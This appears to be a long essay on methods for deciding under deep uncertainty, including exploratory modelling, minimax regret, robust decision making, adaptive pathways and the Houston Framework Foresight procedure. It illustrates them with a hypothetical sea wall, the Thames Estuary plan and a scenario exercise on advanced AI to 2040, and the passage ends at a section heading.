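A council that has written four good scenarios still has to decide how high to build its sea wall. Under deep uncertainty, its advisers disagree about how probable each scenario is, or about the model behind those probabilities. The council therefore can't use the textbook method, which is to weight each scenario by its probability and choose the option with the best average result. Since about 1990, researchers, many of them at RAND, have developed methods for comparing options first and considering probabilities later, if at all. Advisers on AI policy have since adopted some of these methods.

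### Exploratory modelling

Nobody could test World3 against the century it described, and most models that governments use have the same problem. Bankes (1992), in *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis*, traces many of these models' faults to a confusion between two uses of models. Engineers can compare a computer model of a wing with measurements from a real one, and if the two agree, they have reason to trust the model's prediction for a new wing. But nobody can check a model of combat in a third world war this way. Builders of such models often added detail instead, which made the models look realistic without making them accurate. Bankes imagines an army simulation with several million lines of code and hundreds of thousands of inputs. Its staff can run only a few cases and struggle to explain the results.

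In *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis*, Bankes (1993) presents an approach called exploratory modelling to operations researchers. He proposes treating each run of a model as an experiment that shows what would follow if one set of guesses were right. Analysts then run the model with many different sets of guesses and look for conclusions that hold across all of them. Conventional studies end with a sensitivity analysis, in which analysts change a few inputs to see how much the results move. Bankes thinks this analysis should be the main result.

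The formula for how long a resource lasts, from the debate over *The Limits to Growth*, makes a small example.

| | 250-year supply at today's rate of use | 500-year supply at today's rate of use |
|---|---|---|
| **Use grows 4% a year** | 60 years | 76 years |
| **Use grows 1% a year** | 125 years | 179 years |

An analyst who keeps growth at a best estimate of 4% and varies only the supply will conclude that the supply hardly matters. But at 1% growth, doubling the supply adds 54 years, compared with 16 at 4%. The analyst must vary both assumptions to discover that the effect of one depends on the other. In more complicated models, a small change in an input can also make the result jump, so testing only the highest and lowest value of each input may miss the worst case.

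Analysts can't try every combination, since even eight inputs with five values each give 5⁸ = 390,625. They usually take a sample instead, often with Latin hypercube sampling. For 1,000 runs, they divide each input's range into 1,000 slices and use each slice once, combining slices from different inputs at random. The runs then cover each input's range evenly, although most combinations remain untried.

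Such a model can support an argument even though it can't predict. One plausible run is enough to refute a claim that something cannot happen. If a wall would pay for itself even with a slow rise in sea level and low property prices, the council can build it without settling how fast the sea will rise. But agreement between thousands of runs is weaker evidence than it looks, because all the runs share the structure of the model. Bankes therefore recommends using several small models, each designed for a particular question.

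### Regret and the sea wall

Analysts who have run every option in every future need a way to compare the results. Many use regret, as Wack's team did at Shell. If *V(s, f)* is the value of strategy *s* in future *f*, its regret there is the best available value minus its own:

$$\text{regret}(s,f)=\max_{s'}V(s',f)-V(s,f)$$

Suppose the council can build the full wall now, wait, or build a low wall that it can raise later. Its economists score each option on a scale where higher is better (the figures are invented).

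| | Fast rise | Medium rise | Slow rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full wall now | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| Wait | 0 | 50 | 80 |
| Build in stages | 50 | 70 | 65 |

The best scores in the three futures are 60, 70 and 80. Subtracting each option's score from these gives its regret.

| | Fast rise | Medium rise | Slow rise | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full wall now | 0 | 10 | 40 | 40 |
| Wait | 60 | 20 | 0 | 60 |
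| Build in stages | 10 | 0 | 15 | 15 |

Leonard Savage discussed a rule for such cases, which is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest. An option's regret in a given future is how much worse it does than the best option for that future. By this rule the council would build in stages, although that is the best option only if the rise is medium. It can make this choice without estimating how likely each future is. Because regret is measured against the best option in the same future, an option is not marked down just because every option does badly there.

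### Robust decision making

Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, combined regret with exploratory modelling in a procedure called robust decision making. A robust strategy performs acceptably across many plausible futures, though it may be the best in none. The procedure has six steps:

1. List the available actions, the uncertainties, the ways in which different parties would judge success, and the possible relationships between all of these.
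2. Build a model that can generate many different futures, and run each candidate strategy in each of them.
3. Calculate every strategy's regret, once for each way of judging success.
4. Take a strategy that looks good and have the computer search for futures in which it fails.
5. Find out what those futures have in common, design a strategy that copes with them, and go back to step 2.
6. When further revision stops helping, report where the remaining strategy fails and how likely those futures would have to be to justify a different choice.

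Lempert and his co-authors demonstrated this on a hypothetical decision about how to combine economic growth with a healthy environment over the twenty-first century. RAND experts stood in for the interested parties, and the book makes no policy recommendations, but it gives enough numbers for readers to see what the procedure can do.

They adapted a simple model called Wonderland, which divides the world into a rich North and a poor South. Its most important uncertainties included the rates of economic growth and "decoupling", meaning how fast pollution per unit of output falls. They tested 16 strategies, each adding a fixed 0, 1, 2 or 4 percentage points a year to the decoupling rate in each region. Adding one point in both regions did well on a measure of human development in the North, but in futures where growth outpaced decoupling, it failed badly on a worldwide measure that included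 the environment. A crash programme did better in those futures but wasted money in futures where the problem would largely have gone away without it. Every strategy failed badly on at least one of four measures in a wide range of futures.

This part of the study also tested planning with a few scenarios. The Global Scenario Group, an international team of environmental researchers, had used three families of scenarios to argue that the world needed a change of values to avoid social breakdown. Lempert and colleagues reproduced one scenario from each family and found that the one-point strategy worked well in all three, so a planner who had only those scenarios would have called it robust. But it failed in futures only slightly different from the breakdown scenario. The three reproduced scenarios lay close together in the range of plausible futures, although their stories sounded very different.

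The next candidate replaced the fixed effort with a target: from 2010, decoupling had to keep pace with economic growth in both regions, whatever the cost. It did better, so the computer searched for its worst case, starting from 500 random points. In the future it found, cleaning up the South cost about ten times as much as past experience suggested, and meeting the target wrecked the South's economy. The strategy scored −7% on the worldwide measure that includes the environment, while the best alternative scored 6%, a regret of 13 percentage points. Under that alternative, the South ends the century as far ahead of the North as the North is ahead of it today. The book notes that a group of experts would be unlikely to write such a scenario, which is a good reason to have a computer look for failures.

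The revised strategy, "Safety Valve", kept the target but relaxed it in any year when meeting it would cost more than 1% of GDP. *Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005) recommends a similar limit on the cost of cutting greenhouse gas emissions. To see how often Safety Valve failed, the team drew 5,000 sets of assumptions and kept the 2,278 that gave plausible populations in 2050. Safety Valve had a regret above 2% in 51 of these. In its worst case it let pollution grow until epidemics devastated the South, and scored −10%, while even the best alternative scored −2%.

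Should anyone reject a strategy because of 51 bad futures? The best alternative in those futures was a fixed target with no limit on cost. If *φ* is how much likelier each bad future is than each of the other 2,227, a strategy's expected regret is

$$\frac{2227\,R_{\text{other}}+51\,\varphi\,R_{\text{bad}}}{2227+51\,\varphi}$$

where the two *R*s are its average regrets in the two groups. Safety Valve has the lower expected regret until *φ* reaches nearly 10. At that point the bad futures together have a probability of about 18%, compared with 2% if all futures are equally likely. People who disagree about almost everything in the model could still agree that the true figure is below 18%.

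The RAND experts then proposed surprises, including an epidemic and a change in values. The team examined a jump in technology in the most detail, and found that it lowered the threshold from nearly 10 to about 5. The book admits that the experts could probably have broken the strategy with more time, or if the team had been willing to change the model more. The search also finds quirks of a model as readily as dangers in the world. The modellers had left human health out of the goals of future Southern governments, and Safety Valve's worst case depended on that omission.

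### When the list of futures decides the answer

The council's engineers now add a future in which ice sheets break up and the sea rises very fast. The full wall scores 50 in this future and waiting scores 0. Building in stages scores 5, because the city can't raise the low wall in time.

| | Fast | Medium | Slow | Very fast | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full wall now | 0 | 10 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
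| Wait | 60 | 20 | 0 | 50 | 60 |
| Build in stages | 10 | 0 | 15 | 45 | 45 |

Savage's rule now favours the full wall. The engineers have changed the council's best choice without saying how likely a very fast rise is. The main objection to planning without probabilities is that choosing which futures to include affects the decision in the way that assigning probabilities would. Leaving out very fast rise has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero. Including it gives it as much influence as slow rise, even if it is a hundred times less likely.

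A planner who maximises expected value can say how likely it would have to be. If the original three futures are equally likely, stages beat the full wall by an average of 25/3 points across them. The wall beats stages by 45 points if the rise is very fast. With a probability *p* of very fast rise, the planner prefers the wall only if

$$45p>\tfrac{25}{3}(1-p),\quad\text{or}\quad p>0.156$$

If she puts the chance at 5%, she should build in stages, and a council that follows Savage's rule will spend too much on concrete.

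The rule's choice can also depend on which options are listed. With the original three futures, stages won easily. Suppose somebody then proposes moving the whole harbour district uphill at once, which scores 100 if the rise is fast and 0 otherwise. Its largest regret is 80, so nobody following the rule would choose it. But it raises the best possible score for fast rise from 60 to 100. The largest regret for stages therefore grows from 15 to 50, while the wall's stays at 40. Adding an option that the rule rejects has switched its choice from stages to the wall. Expected value doesn't have this fault, because adding an option doesn't change the average score of any other.

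Counting futures doesn't remove the problem, because the result depends on the ranges from which the analysts drew their assumptions. Safety Valve failed in only 2% of the sample, but that share could have been much higher if they had considered only futures with high clean-up costs. The team also excluded more than half of the original 5,000 runs from the count because it judged the populations in them implausible.

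### The defenders' replies

Lempert and colleagues knew about most of the faults in Savage's rule and list several, including its sensitivity to improbable disasters and how easily members of a group can manipulate it. They use regret mainly to find where a strategy fails, and leave the final choice to the people responsible for it. This answers the criticism of the rule but not the objection about the list, since a failure that nobody put on the list can't appear in the results.

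They advise putting too many futures on the list rather than too few. Analysts can examine a doubtful future later and drop it if it proves implausible, but they can't learn anything from a future they left out. The advice is sound as long as someone checks the doubtful futures later. In the flood example, an engineer who included very fast rise just to be safe, and never checked it, would have changed the decision by accident.

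The stronger reply is that probabilities should come last. Conventional analysts ask experts for the probability of every uncertainty and then calculate the best strategy. Robust decision making reverses the order and asks for the probabilities of only the few futures that could change the choice. Its developers regard it as consistent with Bayesian theory, though not with the way most Bayesians work. They also accept that choosing a strategy implicitly treats the futures in which it fails as unimportant. The council needs to know only whether the probability of very fast rise is above or below 16%, and advisers who estimate 2% and 6% can agree that it is below.

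The threshold still depends on the other probabilities. If fast rise makes up half of the remaining probability, and medium and slow rise a quarter each, the threshold falls from 16% to about 8%. If slow rise makes up half, it increases to about 22%. Lempert and colleagues suggest testing a range of probability distributions in the same way as a range of futures. The test is reassuring here because both advisers' estimates are below the threshold in all three cases. If one of them had said 12%, the council would still need to discuss how likely the other futures are.

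A council can also look for a better option. Suppose it builds in stages but pays for deep foundations and a stock of materials, so that it can raise the wall quickly. This lowers the score by four points in each of the original three futures and raises it from 5 to 35 for very fast rise. The new option scores 46, 66, 61 and 35, and its largest regret is 19, well below the wall's 40. The search for better options is probably the best argument for the method, since a calculation that only ranks existing options would not have produced this one. But if the original three futures are equally likely, the new option has the highest expected value only when the probability of very fast rise is between about 12% and 22%. Plain stages do better below that range, and the full wall does better above it.

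*Robust policy analysis for complex open systems* argues on practical grounds that much of what an organisation knows doesn't fit into an agreed model or a probability distribution, so methods that require these at the start have limited use. An engineer may know that the council's contractors always finish late but be unable to say how that affects the probability of a flood. She can still point out which strategies depend on the contractors finishing on time.

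The objection is therefore right that nobody can choose between strategies without some judgement about which futures matter. But the method can reduce the number of judgements that the parties have to agree on. This helps least when several strategies fail in different futures that people consider about equally likely.

### Assumptions, signposts and triggers

Safety Valve and the staged wall both do well because they leave part of the decision until later. Planners had already worked on this idea without large computer models. At RAND, James Dewar and colleagues developed assumption-based planning for the US Army, a method that starts from an existing plan instead of a set of futures. Planners list the assumptions the plan depends on and pick out those that could fail within its lifetime. They then look for signposts that would warn of the failure, shaping actions that would make it less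 likely, and hedging actions that would limit the damage.

The staged wall rests on the assumption that the national government will help pay for the second stage. The signpost is the national flood-defence budget. The council could take a shaping action by pressing for a law that commits the government to paying, and it could hedge by setting some money aside each year. A council could work this out in an afternoon. But people have to notice an assumption before they can write it down, and the assumptions that everyone shares are the hardest to notice.

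In 2013, Marjolijn Haasnoot, Jan Kwakkel and colleagues in the Netherlands published a method called dynamic adaptive policy pathways. Analysts work out the conditions under which each action would stop meeting its objective. They then draw a diagram, similar to an underground railway map, that shows when each action would reach that point and which actions could replace it.

This helps because planners can often specify these conditions without a forecast. Suppose engineers calculate that the low wall protects the harbour until the sea has risen by 60 centimetres. That threshold depends on the wall and the local storms, and people can agree on it while disagreeing about the climate. They need a forecast only to estimate when the sea will reach it. The wall lasts 120 years if the sea rises by half a centimetre a year, 60 years at one centimetre and 20 years at three.

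The council must act before the wall becomes inadequate, because raising it takes time. If the wall fails at a rise of *L*, construction takes *t* years and the sea rises at *v* a year, work has to start when the rise reaches

$$L-vt$$

If construction takes 15 years, the trigger is 45 centimetres when the sea rises one centimetre a year, but only 15 centimetres when it rises three. A council that fixed its trigger at 45 centimetres would have only five years to build if the sea rose at the faster rate. So it should watch the rate as well as the level. But annual sea levels vary by several centimetres around the long-term trend, so engineers may need many years of readings to recognise an acceleration. The council may build too late if it waits to be sure, though it will sometimes build unnecessarily if it reacts quickly.

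London's flood defences are a real case. The Thames Barrier and the walls along the river protect more than a million people. In 2012 the Environment Agency adopted the Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which was based on an expected sea-level rise of up to about 90 centimetres by 2100 but included options for a rise of up to 2.7 metres. The agency left open the choice of a new barrier and worked out when it would have to make that choice. It monitors ten indicators, including sea level, the condition of the walls and how often the barrier closes. When it updated the plan in 2023, it brought forward the date for raising the walls upstream of the barrier from 2065 to 2050.

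This is evidence that an agency can revise such a plan, though nobody will know for decades whether the new date is early enough. The indicators also need interpretation. The barrier closed 50 times in the winter of 2013–14, far more than in any winter before, but mostly because heavy rain had swollen the river. A wet winter could therefore have set off an automatic trigger that used closures as a sign of sea-level rise.

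Adaptive plans depend on future politicians keeping to them. A later council may ignore the trigger because the second stage is expensive, or allow building on the land that a larger wall would need. Today's council can buy that land, but it can't make its successors act. A full wall built now doesn't rely on anyone's future good judgement, an advantage that the payoffs in the example leave out.

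### Danzig and planning to be surprised

Signposts work only for changes that somebody has thought of. In *Driving in the Dark*, Danzig (2011), a former US Secretary of the Navy, discusses how to plan for changes that nobody has thought of. He argues that the American military should keep trying to improve its forecasts but also "prepare to be unprepared", on the assumption that many of them will fail.

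During the Cold War, the Pentagon judged most of its investments against one scenario, a Soviet invasion of Western Europe. Planners assumed that forces able to handle that could handle anything easier. The armoured vehicles they ordered later went to Iraq and Afghanistan, where tanks needed more fuel than local infrastructure could easily deliver and roadside bombs destroyed armoured carriers. Danzig approves of the Pentagon's later move to a range of scenarios, but he thinks scenarios only help evaluate strategies and don't provide them.

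He cites a badly designed ballot paper in Florida to show why forecasts fail. It probably led about 2,000 people in one county to vote for the wrong candidate in 2000, which decided the presidential election and perhaps whether the United States invaded Iraq. The example shows that nobody could have predicted the war from its causes, but planners could still have prepared for one. The United States had fought Iraq in 1991, so a planner could have included a second war in a set of scenarios without foreseeing the ballot problem.

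Danzig recommends that the Pentagon make decisions faster and put off those that can wait, build factories that can switch products, prefer equipment that soldiers can adapt, buy more equipment with a short life, and encourage rival designs. Deciding faster and delaying some decisions both shorten the time between a decision and its consequences, so nobody has to forecast as far ahead. Likewise, if the harbour city could raise its wall in 5 years instead of 15, a trigger of 45 centimetres would be early enough even with the sea rising by three centimetres a year.

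Danzig's most detailed evidence is the delay in buying vehicles that could survive roadside bombs. The bombs caused between 50% and 80% of American deaths in Iraq from mid-2005 to early 2008. All the main types had appeared by 2004 or 2005, yet the Pentagon took more than two years to act on a request for better-protected vehicles. The case supports his emphasis on speed, because better long-range forecasting was unnecessary once the bombs were in use. But a study he cites attributes the delay mainly to service leaders who disliked the vehicles, partly because they hoped such wars would be short. A faster procurement system would have helped less if those leaders had still relied on a forecast of short wars.

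Flexibility also costs money, and Danzig says little about how much to buy. Suppose a vehicle designed to last 20 years costs 100, and one designed to last five costs 35 (again, the figures are invented). Covering the same 20 years takes four of the short-lived vehicles, which cost 140. If there is a chance *q* that the long-lived design becomes useless after ten years and the army has to buy a replacement for another 100, its expected cost is 100 + 100*q*. The short-lived vehicle is cheaper only if *q* is above 40%. A planner who prepares for surprise therefore still has to make a forecast, though an easier one. She can use the army's own records to estimate how often past designs became obsolete within ten years, without knowing which war will make the next one obsolete.

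## 2000 to 2020: the foresight procedure of Bishop and Hines

By the late 1990s, planners had many of these methods to choose from. Peter Bishop taught futures studies at the University of Houston, where Andy Hines, a consultant, later joined him. For years the programme taught the strengths and weaknesses of each method without recommending any, because the staff didn't want to teach a single right way to study the future. Hines and Bishop (2013), in *Framework foresight*, report that this confused newcomers. Each method divided up the work differently, so students struggled to compare methods or know when to use each one.

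Their solution was a standard procedure, Framework Foresight, into which students could fit other methods. Bishop tried out parts of it in the late 1990s and had a prototype by 2000. His version stopped at the forecast, and Hines extended it to planning and action. In 2005 they asked other futurists how they organised their projects and sorted hundreds of replies into six activities: framing, scanning, forecasting, visioning, planning and acting. Students at Houston usually use the procedure for two or three term-long projects. Hines and Bishop found that the standard made other methods easier to teach.

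### A catalogue of scenario techniques

In *The current state of scenario development*, Bishop, Hines and Collins (2007) searched the literature and asked colleagues, found 23 techniques for making scenarios, and sorted them into eight categories. They complained that the two-axis grid had become so popular that most practitioners knew of no other technique. They credited the grid to Pierre Wack, although Wack had found such grids nearly useless.

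| Category | Where the futures come from | A weakness the authors list |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement | A person or group imagines them | Outsiders can't see the reasoning |
| Baseline | Analysts extend present trends | It gives only one future |
| Fixed scenarios | A group fills in the details of ready-made futures | The futures may not matter to the client |
| Event sequences | Events branch, one after another | Events rarely follow a fixed order |
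| Backcasting | A group picks an end state and works back | A fantastic end state may put clients off |
| Dimensions of uncertainty | Analysts combine the outcomes of several uncertainties | It may miss things nobody yet considers uncertain |
| Cross-impact analysis | Experts estimate how each event affects the others | Nobody can estimate so many effects well |
| Modelling | Analysts vary a model's inputs or structure | Analysts can't validate it without full historical data |

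John Anderson of NASA used backcasting to stop engineers from proposing only small improvements. He asked them to imagine that a spacecraft had reached Jupiter in a day and to work out which technologies that would have required. They then worked out what each technology would have needed first, and continued back to the present. Nobody expected to build the spacecraft, but the engineers ended up with a list of research they could start soon.

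Bishop and colleagues also scored each technique's difficulty from 1 to 4 by averaging their own opinions. A lone expert's forecast scored 1.2 and testing a model's sensitivity scored 3.3. The two-axis grid scored 2.6 and morphological analysis 2.3, although elsewhere they call morphological analysis more complicated than the grid. The catalogue helps a group find a technique that suits its time and skills, but its comparisons are based on judgement, and it doesn't measure which techniques led to better decisions.

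### What counts as plausible

The procedure rests on two assumptions from *Teaching about the Future*: that the future is a set of plausible outcomes, and that people can influence which one occurs. Bishop and Hines include an outcome in the set if reasonable, open-minded people would accept its story, which requires them to believe only that it could happen. They compare this with a trial or a novel, in which a lawyer or writer must lay a foundation before the audience will accept a new character or event.

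Audiences accept stories about the future for reasons that have little to do with evidence. Dator (2009), in *Alternative Futures at the Manoa School*, reports that most people begin by assuming that whatever is happening now will continue. For most of his career, people did not want to discuss collapse. After the financial crisis of 2008, some of them almost adopted collapse as the new official view of the future. The crisis was some evidence that economies are fragile, but the chance of a social collapse within 50 years had probably changed much less than people's willingness to discuss it.

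Experienced futurists can also draw the line in the wrong place. In 2013, Hines and Bishop gave pandemics, nuclear war and meteor strikes as examples of things that are merely possible, in contrast to plausible developments that have some evidence behind them. It was a passing remark, but the world had already had at least four influenza pandemics since 1918, the latest in 2009. That is about 4% a year, so the chance of at least one pandemic in the following ten years was roughly

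$$1-0.96^{10}\approx 0.34$$

Covid-19 arrived within seven years. An epidemiologist would have accepted the story immediately, so the test's result depended on who was in the audience. Where people can count past cases, counting them is a better test than asking whether an audience finds the story convincing.

### The procedure as published in 2013

Framework Foresight has nine steps:

1. Define the domain, the region and the time horizon, and list what the study will leave out.
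2. Describe the present: the key facts, the people and organisations with influence, and the recent past.
3. Write the baseline future.
4. Write several alternative futures.
5. State the future the client would prefer.
6. Work out what each future would mean for the client.
7. Turn the most important implications into issues or opportunities, and outline a response to each.
8. Choose signposts that would show which alternative is unfolding.
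9. Summarise the results.

The procedure works best when it is done for a particular client, though students often invent one. Hines and Bishop limit the history in step 2 to the present era and the one before it, because older history, such as the Roman aqueducts in a study of water supply, adds little. They recommend keeping only the best five to ten items under each heading, so that people aren't overwhelmed by detail.

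The information comes mostly from scanning, a systematic search for signs of change. Well-established changes go into the baseline as trends, and weak early signs are used to develop the alternatives. The baseline also draws on cycles such as booms and busts, organisations' announced plans, other people's projections, and things expected to stay the same. It can still contain surprises because trends may conflict, as when a government agency has growing duties and a shrinking budget. Like Kahn's surprise-free projection, the baseline need not be likely, though Hines and Bishop consider it more likely than any other single future.

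Bishop and Hines derive alternatives from the baseline through baseline analysis. The analyst takes a piece of evidence for the baseline, finds the assumption needed to rely on it, states the opposite assumption, and looks for reasons why the opposite might be true. Suppose the evidence is a carmaker's plan, made in 2013, to sell fuel-cell cars by 2020. Relying on the plan means assuming that drivers will have somewhere to refuel. The opposite assumption is that they won't, and a good reason why this might be true is that nobody will build hydrogen stations before there are cars to use them. The analyst can extend this into a future in which drivers buy battery cars instead. Several carmakers did sell fuel-cell cars before 2020, but only a few tens of thousands, while drivers bought millions of battery cars.

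Deriving alternative futures from assumptions is the strongest part of the procedure because it shows readers which assumption has to fail for each alternative to occur. Dewar's assumption-based planning also starts from assumptions, but uses them to protect an existing plan.

Analysts can also look for future events, unresolved issues and new ideas that might disrupt the baseline, then choose those with the greatest impact and uncertainty. Hines and Bishop point out that an event with a 50% chance is more uncertain than a very unlikely one, which almost certainly won't happen. That is correct, but uncertainty in this sense is a poor guide to what people should prepare for. *Teaching about the Future* recommends the attitude of a homeowner who insures against fire, and the chance of a serious fire in any one year is far below 50%.

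For step 6, a group draws a futures wheel, with one change in the centre, the changes it would cause in a ring around it, and further effects in outer rings. Hines and Bishop admit that most of the results are obvious or doubtful, but they expect a few useful surprises. The client then rates each future by its likelihood, impact and how unprepared the client is for it, and gives more attention to issues from the highest-rated futures.

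### Dator's four futures

Dator at first believed that good data and scientific models would reveal one true future. But he kept finding forecasts that contradicted one another, though each made sense if he accepted its premises. He collected images of the future from company plans, laws, political speeches, science fiction, opinion polls and his own students, and found that nearly all of them fitted into four groups.

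The first is continued growth, the official view of modern governments. The second is collapse, in which society falls to a lower level of development or people die out. The third is discipline, in which people organise their lives around values such as religion or love of the land because growth has become impossible or unwelcome. The last is transformation, in which technologies such as AI and genetic engineering turn humanity into something new.

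Dator uses the four futures in workshops. In Hawaii in 2006, his colleagues fitted out four large rooms as the islands in 2050, one for each future, with matching sounds, objects and guides. More than 500 residents spent 45 minutes in one room and then 45 in another. In such exercises, participants are supposed to accept the future they are in without arguing about whether it will happen, and to discuss how to live well in it and what people should do today to bring about its good parts and prevent the bad ones. Afterwards they design a future they would prefer, which is Dator's main purpose.

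He insists that none of the four is a best or worst case. This stops people from dismissing a future they dislike, but it is hard to accept for a collapse that may end in human extinction. He also claims, without giving an argument, that all four are equally probable in the long run. That claim depends on how he groups the images. For a class on space exploration he wrote five futures, two of them versions of continued growth. Those two have a combined probability of 25% if the four groups are equally probable, but 40% if the five stories are. Another of the five begins with a collapse and ends with small self-sufficient communities, so two of his groups can occur one after the other. His categories are based on what people imagine, so they can't supply probabilities.

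### The changes reported in 2020

In *Evolution of Framework Foresight*, Hines (2020) describes adopting Dator's four futures as archetypes, which are general patterns of change that apply to any domain. He uses automated vehicles ten years ahead as an example.

| Dator's future | Houston version | Automated vehicles in about 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Continued growth | Baseline: present trends continue | More trials, mostly in large cities, and disputes over regulation |
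| Collapse | Collapse: the domain stops working properly | Accidents and hacking cause a backlash, and the idea stalls |
| Discipline | New equilibrium: people compromise to save the existing system | Safety problems slow growth, and rivals agree on standards |
| Transformation | Transformation: new rules replace the old ones | Regional systems begin operating, and several city centres rely on shared vehicles |

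The Houston versions are milder than Dator's. In *Fun with scenario archetypes*, Hines explains that collapse need not be an apocalypse and could mean an economy usually in recession. New equilibrium differs most from Dator's original, a disciplined society that changes its values, because Hines's society changes as little as it can. *Differentiating new equilibrium from the baseline* specifies that the response to the threat comes from those who hold power in the present system. If they fail to respond, the baseline continues or collapse may follow.

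A group that uses archetypes has to consider collapse, but the archetypes overlap. In 2023, a driverless Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. California suspended the company's permits, and Cruise's owner, General Motors, gave up on robotaxis in 2024. Also in 2024, Waymo opened its driverless taxi service to everyone in the city. These events fit parts of the baseline, collapse and transformation archetypes, so it would be hard to say which scenario came true.

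Hines also simplified the inputs, reducing nearly a dozen kinds of information to four: trends, issues, plans and projections. Obstacles were later added, according to his website, Hinesight. Analysts group these inputs into about a dozen drivers, or themes of change, and work out how each driver would develop under each archetype. They also divide time into three horizons. The first, usually three to five years, covers the baseline. The second is a transition that typically ends about ten years out, and a new system takes over in the third.

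Clients often asked which future they should focus on, so Hines added an exercise of 30 to 60 minutes in which they rate each scenario for how likely it is and how unprepared they are for it. About 80% of the time, the scenarios get very similar ratings, which he takes as support for paying attention to all of them. Another possible explanation is that the clients know too little to tell the scenarios apart. Clients then choose a strategy, and most back one scenario while making smaller preparations for the rest. The alternatives are to concentrate on what all the scenarios have in common, divide resources equally among them, or bet everything on one.

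Hines says that students and newcomers got good results with archetypes straight away. But his account of the new version doesn't include baseline analysis. A group that starts with "collapse" and looks for a cause may write a vivid story without identifying which present belief is wrong. The 2007 catalogue had also warned that clients may care less about ready-made scenarios. The procedure is modular, so a group can use both archetypes and baseline analysis.

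### An illustration: advanced AI to 2040

This example applies the procedure to AI that can do office work and research. It covers the whole world up to 2040 and is an exercise, not a forecast. The client is an imaginary national science agency that funds laboratories and trains researchers.

In the baseline, AI systems do most routine office work and most research work by 2040. They write the code, run the simulations and draft the papers. Scientists work in smaller teams, choose the questions and check the answers. The largest models use thousands of times as much computing power as those of 2026. Large companies depend on AI systems, and small ones rent them as part of ordinary software.

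| Assumption | Evidence for it | Reason it might fail | Strength of evidence to 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power keeps growing | Large increases every year since about 2010 | Money, electricity or chips run short | Moderate |
| Firms adopt AI | Earlier general-purpose technologies spread widely | Errors, legal liability and the cost of reorganising | Fairly strong |
| People direct research | They still do in 2026 | Laboratories that wait for human decisions fall behind | Weak |

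The first assumption has to mean that computing power grows more slowly than it does now. Developers have increased the computing power used in their largest training runs roughly fourfold a year since about 2010. Another 14 years at that rate would multiply it by 4¹⁴, or about 270 million. If a unit of computing power halves in price every two years, it will be 128 times cheaper by 2040, and developers would still have to spend about two million times as much. The baseline assumes that they spend 100 times as much, so computing power grows 12,800-fold, nearly doubling every year.

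Electric motors are an encouraging precedent for AI adoption. They supplied about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and just over half in 1919. But factories gained most after their owners redesigned them around the motors, so firms may adopt AI by 2040 without yet earning much from it.

There is strong evidence that people direct research in 2026, but much weaker evidence that they will in 2040. OpenAI's agents are getting better at short research tasks, but METR found that models could not yet design useful evaluations. The ability to choose good research tasks could improve much later than the ability to complete them.

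Each assumption, if it fails, gives one alternative:

- **Plateau.** Investors stop paying for larger models in the early 2030s. AI becomes cheap and common but improves slowly, and laboratories again need the junior scientists they had stopped hiring. A signpost would be two years in a row without a larger training run.
- **Unsold machines.** AI systems are highly capable, but firms restrict them to minor tasks after costly mistakes and lawsuits. The signpost is a growing share of trials that firms abandon.
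- **Automated laboratories.** AI systems choose the experiments as well as running them. Discoveries come faster, and people learn afterwards what the laboratories were trying to find. The signpost is the share of projects that begin without a person's approval.

Giving the assumptions probabilities exposes a gap. Suppose that they hold with chances of 60%, 80% and 50%, independently of one another (these figures are invented). The chance of the baseline is

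$$0.6\times0.8\times0.5=0.24$$

The three alternatives together have a 46% chance. In the remaining 30%, at least two assumptions fail, and nobody has written a scenario for that. Some of those combinations are easy to imagine, because developers who can't sell AI will struggle to pay for larger models. The baseline and automated laboratories each have a 24% chance. If an assumption has less than a 50% chance of holding, the baseline is no longer the most likely single future.

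The archetypes help to find another missing future, a new equilibrium. The automated laboratories scenario is a transformation, and the other two alternatives resemble a mild collapse. A new equilibrium might begin with a serious accident, after which governments and AI companies agree that people must approve every research project. Progress would slow, and the existing companies and universities would keep their positions.

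A futures wheel for automated laboratories might start with the loss of junior research jobs. Fewer people would then learn to do research, and by 2040 the agency might not find enough experts to check the machines' results. Training people to check results would help in this future, in the plateau and in the baseline, and would waste little money if firms reject AI. A large computing centre is a riskier purchase, so the agency could build it in stages and watch the signposts.

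### Prepared rather than right

Hines and Bishop support the procedure mainly by citing experience with it. Students found it helpful, and graduates who used it at work generally reported good results. Hines adds that it worked well in client projects from 2014 onwards. The technique has also spread beyond the university, and the United Nations Development Programme now explains the four Houston archetypes in its guidance. This suggests that the procedure is teachable and that people like using it, but it doesn't show that the procedure improves foresight.

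*Teaching about the Future* counts 316 statements about the benefits of foresight, which Hines took from an earlier book of advice by about three dozen futurists. The most common benefit was more creative, broader and deeper insight, which accounted for 17% of the statements. Anticipating change and avoiding surprise accounted for 11%. These figures reflect what futurists believe they provide, and nobody had checked with clients whether they received these benefits.

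Hines, Benoit and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping Archetype Scenarios across the Three Horizons*, tested part of the method on 78 old sets of scenarios. They expected the baseline to dominate the first horizon, collapse or new equilibrium the second, and transformation the third. According to *Is collapse the most common pathway to transformation*, they decided which archetype best described each domain at the scenarios' target date, and assigned the horizon from that. A domain in collapse was therefore in the second horizon by definition, so this step couldn't test whether collapse belongs there. The researchers also used only sets that fitted the archetypes, and they came from the programme that had developed the technique. The outcomes could still show how often domains had changed by the target date.

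For Bishop and Hines, success means being prepared for whatever happens rather than predicting it accurately, and failure means being surprised. They compare this to driving in a storm, when a driver watches for potholes and stalled cars and is glad if there are none. The comparison is reasonable, but preparation costs money, and they concede that nobody can prepare for everything. A client with four scenarios and no idea how likely each one is can't tell whether it has prepared too much or too little.

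Being prepared also requires some accuracy, because a client with plans for four futures will be surprised if a fifth happens. Outsiders could check the accuracy of projects by Houston's students, who have used the procedure since 2000. Hines and Bishop mention 2020 and 2025 as typical time horizons. If the university has kept the projects, people who haven't read them could list the main changes in each domain since the projects were written, and others could count how many of those changes appeared in at least one of the students' futures.

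## 2000 to the present: how accurate long-range forecasts and foresight methods have proved

In most tests of long-range forecasting, judges go through a list of old predictions and decide which came true. Few of the forecasters expected their predictions to be scored, so the judges have to work with loose wording and missing dates. Experiments have tested methods such as Delphi and scenarios more directly, but mostly with students and over short periods.

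### The hundred forecasts of Kahn and Wiener

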